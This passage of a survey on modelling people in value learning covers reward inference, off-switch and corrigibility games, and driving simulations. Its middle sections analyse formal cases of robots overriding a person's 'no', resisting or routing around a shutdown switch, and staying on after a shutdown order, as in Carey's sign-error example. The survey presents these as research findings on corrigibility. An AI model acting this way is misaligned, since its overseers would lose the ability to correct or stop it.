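The assumptions differ even more. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, and treat the ambiguity that remains even with a correct model as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate reply that most real problems violate this assumption, and call strong log-concavity an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues left mostly unexamined. Strong log-concavity requires curvature in every direction, but potential shaping changes the reward without changing behaviour, so the log-probability of every action is flat in that direction. If the robot considers all possible reward functions, then even the Boltzmann model is not strongly log-concave, and the encouraging theorem does not apply. The theorem needs a smaller set of candidates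 with no flat directions, such as the single-number candidates in Hong and colleagues' simulations. This difference in hypothesis spaces also explains why Hong and colleagues can bound the damage from a wrong discount factor while Skalse and Abate prove that no useful bound exists.

Skalse and Abate's guarantees fail if there is even one pair of reward functions that the robot might confuse, whereas Hong and colleagues average over datasets and over the situations a person gets into. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case and explain how a prior could soften it. Suppose the true reward function belongs to some set of likely ones with probability 1 − δ, and the robot favors explanations from that set. Then the model only has to tolerate errors within the set, and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. A sensible set would probably exclude reward functions with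 an enormous bonus for visiting the counter.

This makes the choice of hypothesis space unusually important. A narrow space can make an otherwise impossible inference manageable, but only if it contains what the person wants. In the sugar bowl example, it did not. Skalse and Abate advise using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, examining the reward functions it produces, and combining it with other sources of data.

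### Good predictions, wrong values

Predictive accuracy, the natural check on a human model, can favor a model that is wrong about what the person cares about. Steinhardt and Evans give an example in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but small errors elsewhere in it might lower its accuracy below 99%. A robot that kept the more accurate model would then wrongly conclude that the person enjoys boring tasks.

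The constant c in Hong and colleagues' theorem is tiny here. Enjoying the task and working towards the goal lead to almost the same behaviour, so the likelihood is nearly flat between them, and the error in the inferred values can be very large even when the KL divergence is small.

A person's lack of information can mislead a robot in a similar way. For example, someone might walk to a café without knowing that it has already closed. If the robot assumes that people know everything relevant, it may infer that the person wanted a walk, and so fail to mention the opening hours next time.

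Steinhardt and Evans also ran a small simulation of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper. Doing the work has a utility of -1 for her, and finishing brings a reward that the robot has to infer, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. A perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last. One robot assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it was very confident that she cared less about the paper than about avoiding the work. A robot that acted on this might have stopped reminding her just when a reminder would have been useful. When she finished, its estimate went back to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second robot also allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a pull towards the present strong enough that people keep putting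 off what they plan to do tomorrow, and it never became confident that Alice didn't care.

A model with the right goals may take a long time to predict behaviour better than one with the wrong goals. Steinhardt and Evans take seriously the argument that it should do so eventually, since it also predicts the details of how people work. But they point out that in language modelling, models that treated a sentence as a simple chain of words long predicted text better than models built on grammar. They tentatively suggest identifying the few predictions that depend most on the reward and concentrating on getting those right. For the person with the boring task, the prediction to get right is the one for day 100.

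## When a robot with wrong assumptions should defer to a person: formal models

A robot that has settled on the wrong cup does no harm if it stops when the person says "no", but whether it stops also depends on its assumptions. If its prior makes it nearly certain what the person wants, and its human model assigns people a high error rate, it will treat the "no" as a mistake.

### The off-switch game

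Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this problem to a single decision. In this assistance game, the robot has a plan, and it can

- act at once, which gives the person whatever the plan is worth;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0; or
- defer, which means announcing the plan and letting the person either approve it or switch the robot off.

The person knows what the plan is worth. The robot has only a prior.

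Let G be the expected gain, which is the probability that the plan is good times its average value when it is good. Let L be the expected loss, calculated the same way for a bad plan and written as a positive number. Acting is worth G − L, and switching off is worth 0. A flawless person approves every good plan and stops every bad one, so deferring to them is worth G, which is never less than either. Deferring is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad, even if it is 99% sure the plan is good.

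A robot may gain little by deferring to a person. If it would otherwise act, the advantage of deferring is L, which shrinks towards zero as the robot grows surer that its plan is good.

Real people also make mistakes. If they misjudge a plan with probability e, deferring is worth (1 − e)G − eL, a special case of a formula derived in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017). The advantage of deferring over acting falls to L − e(G + L), so the robot defers only if e is below L/(G + L).

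Suppose a plan is worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad. The robot believes that the plan is good with probability 0.9 and that people misjudge plans 20% of the time. The table shows what the robot calculates from these beliefs, and what it would calculate if one of them were different.

| Probability that the plan is good | How often people misjudge | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Better choice |
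|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 7 | 6.8 | Act |
| 0.7 | 20% | 1 | 4.4 | Defer |
| 0.9 | 5% | 7 | 8.45 | Defer |

The robot acts without asking. If the plan's true chance of being good is 0.7, the robot is too sure of what the person wants, and not asking leaves the person worse off by 3.4 on average. If the robot's estimate of 0.9 is right but people err only 5% of the time, it underestimates people's judgment, and the loss is 1.45. Either wrong belief leads the robot to override someone it should have listened to, and it cannot detect the mistake from its own calculation.

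This robot would stop deferring once people erred more than 18% of the time. If it were 99% sure of the same plan, the cut-off would be 2%.

The pattern of people's mistakes also matters. The table assumes that people err equally often whatever the stakes, but a Boltzmann-rational person errs less when the stakes are higher. If such a person wrongly rejects a +10 plan 20% of the time, they approve a −20 plan only 6% of the time. Deferring is then worth 7.08, and the robot asks after all.

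Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used Boltzmann errors in their own analysis. For a robot whose prior over the plan's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they proved that

advantage of deferring = σ² × (average slope of approval) − |μ| × P(person overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope is how fast the probability of approval rises as the plan gets better. The first term is therefore large when the robot is unsure and the person is discerning. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if something random, such as lightning, pressed the switch as often as the person does. The paper's example of a robot that shouldn't defer is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler's judgment is poor, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

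Designers can't fix overconfidence by making every robot very unsure. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer, but uncertainty beyond the correct level made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### Asking and then ignoring the answer

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) distinguishes deferring to someone from learning from them. A robot that maximises expected value has no reason to avoid free information, so it will be willing to hear the person's answer, but it may not follow it. In the example above, a "no" from someone who errs 20% of the time lowers the probability that the plan is good from 0.9 to 0.69. The plan's expected value is still 0.77, so a robot free to decide for itself would go ahead.

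In Neth's example, a robot is deciding whether to book a hotel that it believes is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. The robot stops deferring if it thinks the user's answers are misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. For any error rate above zero, a confident enough prior will make the robot stop deferring. Neth grants that ignoring a misleading answer can be sensible if the prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from writing down the correct reward function, and they now have to write down a good prior, which is presumably just as hard.

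Even with a correct prior and a perfectly rational user, a robot may be right not to ask if each of them knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has code for deleting files. The robot knows whether the code suits the old or the new operating system, and the user knows only which system the computer has. Running the old code gains 3 on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. Running the new code gains 5 on the new system but crashes the old one, losing 5. If the robot always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only on the new system, and the average payoff is 1. If the robot runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues also show that when the person has more information, the robot's best policy can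 be to defer less often.

### Obedience and inference

The off-switch game has one round, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in every round and can either follow it or do what it infers the person would prefer. The person's preferences stay fixed, and the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, such as a drink's sweetness and temperature. The robot knows the features and has to learn the weights from the orders.

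If the robot's model is right, a robot that infers what the person wants from their orders does at least as well on average as one that blindly obeys, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. A long record of orders lets the robot recognise a mistaken one. But the robot can gain only by sometimes disobeying, because an obedient robot carries out all of the person's mistaken orders. In simulations with ten features and ten possible actions, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. With a less rational person, the robot eventually gained more but took longer to do so.

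How the robot estimates the weights affects how it treats a correction. If its model is correct, the best estimate is the posterior mean, which uses Bayes' rule to take the prior into account. Milli and colleagues compared this with the *maximum likelihood* estimate, which ignores the prior and picks the weights that make the orders most probable. When people are Boltzmann-rational, the maximum-likelihood robot obeys the first order whenever any robot of this kind would. A wrong β doesn't change its actions, although it can change those of the robot that uses a prior.

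Wrong features do more damage than a wrong β. In the simulations, a robot whose model was missing features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Superfluous features made a robot obey more than it would have with the true model, but it still learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

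A person's orders can also reveal that the robot's model is missing features. Suppose the robot scores drinks only by sweetness, with a weight that is either positive or negative. If someone orders the medium-sweet drink, perhaps because it is the hot one, no weight makes that drink the best choice. Milli and colleagues used such mismatches to test the robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the maximum-likelihood estimate from that order alone would have led to the same action. If the actions differ too often, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The test can't detect a wrong model that is still able to explain every order.

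### Carey's objection

People want an off switch mainly for the case in which the designers have made a mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the theorem about deferring assumes they haven't. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games. A robot is *corrigible* if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down.)

In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50, depending on a parameter θ that only the person knows. Both values of θ are equally likely. In one case out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot score the bad outcome as +54 instead of −50. The robot then takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. An off switch does not prevent this if the robot can decide whether to obey it. The robot's uncertainty about θ does not protect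 the person either, because the error is in the formula that turns θ into a reward. The bad outcome happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person could gain even in the best case.

Carey then tries several repairs.

- Hard-wiring the robot to obey a shutdown order works in the basic game. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which nobody can reach the switch, it does.
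- A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty robot stop, but a sound robot then shuts down too and is useless.
- Compensating the robot for exactly what it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the switch costs it something. It fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit, for example because the switch's parts are useful elsewhere.

The test by Milli and colleagues doesn't solve this problem either. A robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action could predict every order perfectly during the trial period and afterwards always perform the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would then never shut down. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that keeps working when the rest of the system is wrong, and that the robot has no incentive to remove.

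One reply is that this holds the theorem to too high a standard. Gleave, who wrote *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) with Freedman, comments beneath the essay that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly. To Gleave's knowledge, the inventors of assistance games never believed that the games solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. That is a fair defence of the inventors, but a designer still has to expect errors. Gleave agrees, and describes a robot that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the robot concludes that the user is biased against admitting how much they like vanilla.

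Freedman and Gleave show that the result can fail without any programming error. If the game lasts 100 rounds and the person answers the first proposal with a shutdown order, the best robot stays on, does nothing for a round, and then proposes something else. If the person can answer "wait" as well as "off", the best robot obeys shutdown orders again. If answering takes effort, the best robot will sometimes act without asking. Freedman and Gleave point out that these failures are fairly mild, because the robot typically pauses and is unlikely to carry out a plan that the person has just rejected, but this reassurance does not apply to Carey's sign error.

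Another response is to concentrate on wrong models of people, and to treat human error as harmless as long as the robot knows exactly how people err. In the discussion under the essay, Freedman doubts that anyone can eliminate modeling errors and prefers robots that stay uncertain about their model of the human. This would help in the worked example, where the robot was sure of its 20%, but not with a mistake that none of the robot's candidate models allows for.

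More recent work tries to make robots defer without relying on their uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a separate objective that strictly outranks the task, so no error in the task reward can outweigh it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a construction that applies to any goal, including one unrelated to the person's preferences. Both approaches are closer to what Carey asked for, although an error in the deference objective itself would still matter. The objection still applies to robots that defer because they are uncertain, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats it.

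### People who teach and people who just act

So far the person has answered only "yes" or "no". Often the robot can learn only from the person's actions, and the person may choose them to teach the robot, as in the paperclip example. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person who does this *pedagogic* and one who simply does the task *literal*. A *literal robot* assumes the person is literal, while a *pragmatic robot* assumes the person is pedagogic.

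*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) shows that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the person first, to build one of two shapes. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants the wide shape has to place their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can place it in either position, so a literal robot expects them to choose the side half the time.

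A block at the side therefore only doubles the odds on the wide shape, however rational the robot assumes the person is. If the robot's prior for the tall shape is above 2/3, the tall shape remains more likely, and the robot puts its own block on top. If the person starts with the top instead, the robot fills in the side. The robot builds the tall shape in both cases, so the person has no way to get the wide one.

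The pragmatic robot reasons one step further, imagining a person who anticipates a slightly erratic literal robot. If this person wants the tall shape, they do better to place their block on top, because the literal robot is then more likely to respond correctly. A block at the side must therefore mean the wide shape. In the limit of perfect rationality, the pragmatic robot becomes certain of the right shape after one move, starting from any prior that gives both shapes nonzero probability. The paper proves that this is an optimal solution to the whole game if each goal has best actions that it shares with no other goal and the person loses no reward by signalling.

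The proof also relies on the usual assumption in assistance games that both players know the prior. The person has to work out what a literal robot would conclude from each move, which depends on its prior. Someone who misjudges that prior might send the wrong signal, though not in the block example, because there the side means the wide shape under every prior.

The prior still affects how strong the signal is. When the robot is nearly sure of the tall shape, a person who wants that shape hardly needs to signal, since the robot will probably build it anyway. They might then put their block at the side, which makes that placement weaker evidence for the wide shape. With the imagined literal robot's β set to 1 and a prior of 0.8 for the tall shape, the paper's formulas show that a block at the side brings the robot to even odds if the person's β is about 3. If the prior is 0.99, the person's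 β has to be about 270. No real person is that precise, so a confident wrong prior is still hard to correct in practice. The robot's list of goals also has to be complete, because a person who wants a third shape has no way to signal it.

The pragmatic robot can also go wrong because the person may not be teaching. Suppose 90% of people want the tall shape, the robot's prior reflects this, and nobody makes a slip. The table shows how often the robot completes the wrong shape.

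| | Literal person | Teaching person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 10% | 10% |
| Pragmatic robot | 45% | 0% |

The 45% comes from people who want the tall shape but happen to start at the side, which the pragmatic robot takes as a signal that they want the wide one.

Milli and Dragan proved that the ranking in this table holds in every game where the person and robot share a payoff. A pragmatic robot does at least as well as a literal robot when the person is teaching, because the pragmatic robot's policy is the best response to teaching. A literal robot does at least as well with a teaching person as with a literal one, because teaching is meant to improve on literal behaviour. A pragmatic robot can't do better than a literal robot when the person is literal, because the literal robot's policy is then the best response. A robot that mistakes a teaching person for a literal one therefore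 does at least as well as a robot that mistakes a literal person for a teacher.

They then tested the two robots on recordings of 60 people moving through a grid in which each of three tile colours could be safe or cost points. Some participants knew that a learner would watch their route and that the learner's points would be added to their own. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teaching people. More surprisingly, the literal robot was also more accurate than the pragmatic robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant.

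Part of the reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In simulation, that mixture lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's. But the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified. A human model that predicted the teachers' moves much better did not improve the robot's inferences about the tiles.

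*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do, however accurate its model is, and so gives them more control. In the block example, anyone who knows the convention can get either shape from the pragmatic robot, while the literal robot always builds the tall one. People who don't know that they are signalling lose out. The paper's evidence is a calculated example without human participants, so it doesn't show how quickly people would learn the convention.

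## Simulation studies: built-in structure compared with learning from data

In 2019, Swamy and colleagues tried to measure in simulation how much data a good assumption about people saves, and how wrong the assumption can be before a robot would do better without it. Designers can't learn either from proofs and one-move games. Swamy and colleagues programmed an artificial driver, put a robot car on the road with it, and compared robots that assumed a great deal about this driver with robots that had to learn from data.

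### A merge that depends on the other driver

The simulated road has three lanes. The robot starts in the middle lane, and two trucks ahead of it block the middle and right lanes. The simulated person drives behind the robot, in the left or middle lane. The robot can let the person pass and then pull in behind, but it gets a higher reward if it moves left in front of the person. That works only if the person makes room, so the robot needs to model how its own movements can slow the person down.

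The simulated driver plans five steps ahead. Its goals are to make progress, stay clear of other cars and lane edges, keep on the road, and avoid harsh braking or steering. It also has access to the robot's plan, which no real driver does. Swamy and colleagues built all of this into the theory-of-mind robot except the weight of each goal, which the robot estimated by inverse reinforcement learning. This was the best possible case for such a robot, because its assumptions were exactly right.

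The black-box robot used a neural network to predict the person's next moves from the robot's plan and the recent movements of both cars. Swamy and colleagues trained the network on three kinds of data.

- *Off-policy data* comes from a robot that behaves differently from the one that will use the model. Here it came from a car that drove near the person at constant speed.
- *On-policy data* comes from the robot's own driving. The robot drives with its current model, adds what it saw to the data, refits the model and drives again.
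- The third dataset mixed on-policy data with near-optimal merges, which the researchers generated by letting a robot plan with the person's true decision rule. A real robot could not do this, although recordings of people merging around each other might come close.

The source of the data matters because errors compound. If a model has an error rate of ε on the data it learned from, its total error over T steps of use can grow with εT² instead of εT. An early mistake takes the robot into situations that the data doesn't cover, where the model makes more mistakes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first error, then gets every later step wrong. Over 100 steps it makes 37 errors on average, compared with one if the errors were independent.

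Before the comparison, both models learned from recordings of the person driving alone. The theory-of-mind robot merged in front of the person from the start, even though its training data included no interactions. Its model had kept some weight on avoiding other cars, so its planner could predict that a person would slow down for a car pulling in. The black-box network made almost the same predictions at this stage, but they hardly changed when the robot's plan changed, because its training data contained no examples of people reacting to other cars. A robot will wait for the person to pass if its model predicts that they will keep going whatever it does.

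More off-policy data did not change this. The person reacts only mildly to a car cruising nearby, and the network did not extrapolate from mild reactions to the strong one that a merge produces. On-policy data failed for a different reason. The robot's model predicted no reaction to a merge, so the robot never tried one and never recorded the reaction that would have corrected the model.

The black-box robot escaped this trap only with the near-optimal merges, and it needed about ten times as much data as the theory-of-mind robot. Swamy and colleagues report that its reward reached the theory-of-mind robot's, but that on average it still let the person pass first, so the match was probably incomplete. The ranking stayed the same when they removed the limits on how hard the cars could accelerate and turn.

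If the theory-of-mind robot's model had started with no weight on avoiding other cars, and its data had contained no reactions, it would have behaved just like the black-box robot. So part of the theory-of-mind robot's advantage came from a lucky initial weight.

The model-free robot, which learned by trial and error, needed several orders of magnitude more data and still performed much worse than the others. It had no model of how cars move, so it couldn't plan ahead, and random actions rarely produce the precise steering a merge needs. Trial and error has since produced better results. *CaRL* (2025) used it to train a driving policy on 500 million samples in nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. The policy scored 90.6 out of 100 among cars that react to it, the best result of any learned planner in the comparison and close to the leading rule-based planner's 92. But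 the other cars in the simulator follow a simple formula, so more practice takes only more computing time, whereas no robot will get 500 million samples of real people making room for it.

### Drivers who break the assumptions

Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated person in eight ways without changing what the theory-of-mind robot assumed.

| Altered driver | What is different |
|---|---|
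| Obstructed view | Doesn't see cars in the blind spots |
| Lane-predicting | Swerves out of the lane as soon as the robot angles slightly towards it |
| Short-sighted | Plans one step ahead instead of five |
| Uneven distance | Minds a car in the same lane more than one alongside |
| Limited control | Can accelerate and turn only half as hard |
| Blind-spot-protective | Dislikes having a car in the blind spot |
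| Panicking | Has limited control and stops at once if a car is less than two car-lengths behind |
| Aggressive | Wants to stay in front of the robot |

The theory-of-mind robot started ahead with all of these drivers. The black-box robot, which again learned from near-optimal merges where possible, caught up in most cases given enough data. It did not overtake the theory-of-mind robot, even though a flexible network can in principle fit any of these drivers and the theory-of-mind model can't.

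In several cases the altered driver was slower or less forceful, which made the merge easier. The aggressive driver is more instructive, since Swamy and colleagues designed it to make the theory-of-mind assumption dangerous. The robot expected this driver to slow down more than they did. It also planned only a few steps ahead, and over so short a stretch, merging in front of an aggressive driver is not worthwhile. A robot with correct predictions would therefore have held back. The wrong prediction happened to offset the short-sighted planning, because it made the merge look worthwhile, and merging earned more reward over the whole drive.

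This is weak support for the theory-of-mind model. The merge succeeded only by the reward function that the researchers had chosen, and few passengers would want a car that cuts in front of an aggressive driver because it wrongly predicts that the driver will brake. In another task, the same two faults could add up instead of cancelling out. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that a black-box model with enough of the right data would usually perform better eventually.

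They also tested how well the models transferred by pairing each robot, trained on the original driver, with the altered drivers without further training. The theory-of-mind robot did better with the short-sighted, limited-control and panicking drivers than with the original, because these drivers were easier to merge in front of. The black-box model received unfamiliar inputs and predicted badly. The theory-of-mind robot also coped better with the aggressive driver and the one with blind spots. The lane-predicting and blind-spot-protective drivers behaved so much like the original that both robots did about as well as before.

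### Accurate predictions and useful ones

A prediction can be accurate, meaning close to what the person does, without being useful, meaning that it leads the robot to a better plan. Swamy and colleagues encountered this problem in an earlier version of their task, before they settled on the merge. The robot approached from behind, and its gowas for the person to move over. Almost any prediction, right or wrong, had the person leaving the lane, so the robot chose the same plan with a poor model as with a good one.

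The merge involved one scripted driver, but the same gap appears with recorded traffic. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested several motion predictors with two planners in 50 nuPlan scenes of close interaction, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. One planner uses only the most likely future, while the other prepares separate plans for several possible futures and delays choosing between them. The table gives results for a perfect predictor that had seen the recording, a large neural network called MTR, a version of MTR with 86% fewer parameters, and simple formulas that extend each road user's current motion.

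| Predictor | Average error in metres (best guess) | Driving score, planner with one future | Driving score, planner with several futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| MTR | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Small MTR | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Simple formulas | 1.5 to 2.9 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The planner that considered only one future did no better with MTR than with formulas whose prediction errors were much larger. Even with perfect predictions, it collided in 12% of scenes, compared with 2% for the planner that considered several futures, so better prediction could not have fixed its main problem. It was also sensitive to predictions that jumped from one moment to the next, because it kept changing its plan to follow them. Prediction contests don't measure this because entrants submit only one prediction per scene.

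With 50 scenes, one collision changes the collision rate by two percentage points, so the small network's lead over the large one may be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the large network's extra 56 million parameters did not visibly improve driving. The other road users also replayed their recorded movements whatever the robot did. This made the predictors easy to compare, but it removed the reactions that the merge had depended on.

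One remedy is to measure accuracy while the robot is driving. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found a large disparity between accuracy on fixed recordings and driving performance, but accuracy correlated strongly with driving performance when measured in the situations the robot's own driving produced. The distinction between off-policy and on-policy data therefore applies to testing too.

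Another approach is to score what matters for safety. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) looks at the robot's own planned path. Earlier work had found that the distance between this path and the one a human driver took does not reliably predict how well the robot will drive. A score that multiplies ratings for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress ranked eight driving systems almost as a full simulation did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Eight systems is a small sample. The paper suggests that small deviations that grow into failures may explain part of the remaining difference between the rankings.

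### Simulated people as practice partners

Engineers also use human models as practice partners for robots that learn by trial and error. They usually pick the model whose behaviour most resembles recorded human behaviour. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, tested whether this choice produces the best robots. They suspected *objective mismatch*, where a model does well on the measure used to choose it but poorly at its intended task.

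They built eight models of motorway drivers. Three combine a standard lane-changing rule with one of three established car-following formulas (Gipps, Krauß and the Intelligent Driver Model), whose main settings they estimated from drone recordings of German motorways. Three are neural networks that learned to predict recorded drivers' actions. The last two accelerate and steer at random, as baselines. The table shows how often each model crashed in simulation. It also shows how far each model's speeds, accelerations, following distances and speeds relative to the car in front differed from real drivers', measured by average KL divergence.

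| Driving model | Crash rate | Average difference from real drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Gipps | 0% | 0.23 |
| Krauß | 0% | 0.29 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.06% | 0.31 |
| Behaviour cloning, simple network | 63% | 0.03 |
| Network that predicts a mixture of possible actions | 49% | 0.10 |
| Network that also uses past movements | 45% | 0.15 |
| Random | 91% | 0.05 |
| Random, with wider swerves | 98% | 0.06 |

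By this measure, the cloned driver that crashed 63% of the time was the most humanlike, and even random driving was more humanlike than any of the rule-based models. The measure compares how often each speed or distance occurs and ignores the order of events, so a crash has little effect on the score. A model that drives in many different ways also receives a small penalty, because KL divergence mainly penalises a model for rarely doing what people do. On some of the other measures, the random drivers were very far from real ones.

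The neural drivers probably crash because their errors compound. They learned from situations that human drivers got into, and human drivers are rarely in the situations that follow a network's small steering mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues trained a robot car in traffic simulated by each of eight driving models. They then tested every robot with all eight models, refitted where possible to recordings not used in training, and averaged the results. They did the same for a robot that takes an object from a person's hand, using six models of the giver based on 1,281 recorded handovers. For each similarity measure, they calculated a regret, which is 0 if the model that scores best on the measure is also the best one for training the robot, and 1 if it is the worst.

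On the motorway, choosing a driver model by the average difference in the table gave a regret of 0.00. The chosen model was the cloned driver, and although it was crash-prone, the robot that practised with it did best overall. In the handover task, choosing by the same kind of average gave a regret of 1.00. The chosen giver model combines a spring-like pull towards the handover point with a learned force that shapes the path. It moved more like the recorded people than any other giver, but it was the worst partner to practise with. The best partner was a neural network with one of the largest average differences from real people.

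No measure worked in both tasks under all settings. In the handover task, the widely used Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets of data, ranked the worst giver first every time. On the motorway, its regret ranged from 0.00 to 0.85 depending on the size of the network that condensed the trajectories before the comparison. Density, which counts how many simulated trajectories fall close to real ones, never had a regret above 0.07 in the handover task, but on the motorway its regret was usually 0.44 or more when a network condensed the trajectories.

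Five of the eight motorway test partners crash at least 45% of the time, so a high overall average partly reflects how well a robot copes with terrible drivers. This favours robots that practised with such drivers, and the average is a poor guide to how robots would perform in ordinary traffic.

This objection doesn't apply to another of the study's results. In traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, whose drivers hardly ever crash, a robot that had practised with that same model earned an average reward of 26.9. Robots that had practised with any of the other five models, two rule-based and three neural, earned more. So practising with the behaviour it would later meet was not the best preparation for the robot.

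Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners work like adversarial training, in which a learner improves by facing hard cases. The partners' behaviour must still have some order, because robots that practised with random drivers did poorly. The trap in the merge may also be part of the explanation, since a robot surrounded by careful drivers seldom gets into danger and so has little chance to learn how to get out of it. The pattern was weaker in the handover task, where both sides have to work towards the same meeting point.

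### Habits from data, interaction from structure

After the merge study, Swamy and colleagues wanted hybrids that would use built-in structure when data is scarce and stay flexible when it is plentiful. Designers have since tried several ways of combining built-in structure with learning, including models written as short programs and hybrids tested with human participants. In *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025) learn each person's habits from data and build structure into the model of how people respond to one another.

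Their method has two stages. First a neural network learns how individuals move, treating each person in a recorded crowd as if they were alone. The result is a habit, meaning a probability for every path the person might take. The second stage assumes that everyone balances their habit against the cost of getting in each other's way. Each person i chooses probabilities πᵢ over paths to minimise

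Σⱼ E[cost(path of i, path of j)] + KL(πᵢ ‖ habitᵢ)

where the sum is over the other people. The solution is

πᵢ(path) ∝ habitᵢ(path) × exp(−expected cost of that path, given what the others do)

This is the Boltzmann formula with each option's weight multiplied by the person's habitual probability of choosing it. If someone normally passes oncoming people on the left and right equally often, and an approaching stranger adds 2 to the cost of the right-hand path, the probability of going left rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

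The stranger is doing the same calculation, so each person's probabilities depend on everyone else's. The method updates one person after another until nobody would gain by changing, which is called a Nash equilibrium. The cost function is a neural network. To train it, the method solves the game for recorded situations, compares the predicted paths with the real ones, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Inferring what players want from how they play is called an *inverse game*, and it extends inverse reinforcement learning to several people at once.

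In the test, a robot and four simulated people start on a circle with a four-metre radius. Each has to reach the opposite side, so their shortest paths all cross in the middle. The method learned from 50 demonstrations in under 20 minutes.

| Robot | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Knows everyone's true costs | 0% |
| Knows how the others decide and the range of their priorities | 2% |
| Habits and inverse game | 1% |
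| Habits only | 8% |
| Ignores the need to avoid others | 17% |

Noise in the robot's measurements raised the method's collision rate to 2%. *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* (Sun and Murphey, 2025) describes the same task with 100 trials, so a difference of one percentage point is a single collision, which is too small to be meaningful. The gap between 1% and 8% is more convincing, and it comes from the structure alone, because both robots had learned the same habits from the same data.

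The simulated people suited this structure unusually well. They were game players whose actions came from a standard program that computes an equilibrium, and they assumed the robot was a game player too. The robot didn't know their costs or which program they used, but its main assumption, that people settle into mutually sensible responses, was built into the simulation. Someone like the aggressive driver, who wants what the robot is trying to avoid, would be a harder test. Sun and colleagues plan to try the method on recordings of real people.

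### What simulated people cannot show

Simulated people are also used to test robots, and their behavior can determine which robot passes. Many driving benchmarks simulate traffic with the Intelligent Driver Model. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Planners Meet Reality* that these simulated cars only follow the one in front and can't react to a car in the next lane, which can hide a planner's faults and bias the rankings. For example, such a car would never make room for a robot trying to merge.

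*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced these cars with simulated drivers that had learned from data, and rescored the same planners. On its harder scenes, the change reversed the ranking of two planners.

| What controls the test car | Score with rule-based traffic | Score with learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF, a learned planner | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Replay of the original human driver | 68.8 | 85.9 |

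The last row is some evidence that the learned traffic is more realistic. The human driver's route had worked among the real drivers that day, so a low score for the same route suggests that the simulated drivers behaved differently from the real ones. The learned traffic may still rank the planners in the wrong order. Jiang and colleagues found with their cloned drivers that a model can match many statistics of human driving and still crash in most of its runs.

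Their own study has the same limitation. It trained and tested its robots with models, so it can't show which training partner best prepares a robot to work with people.

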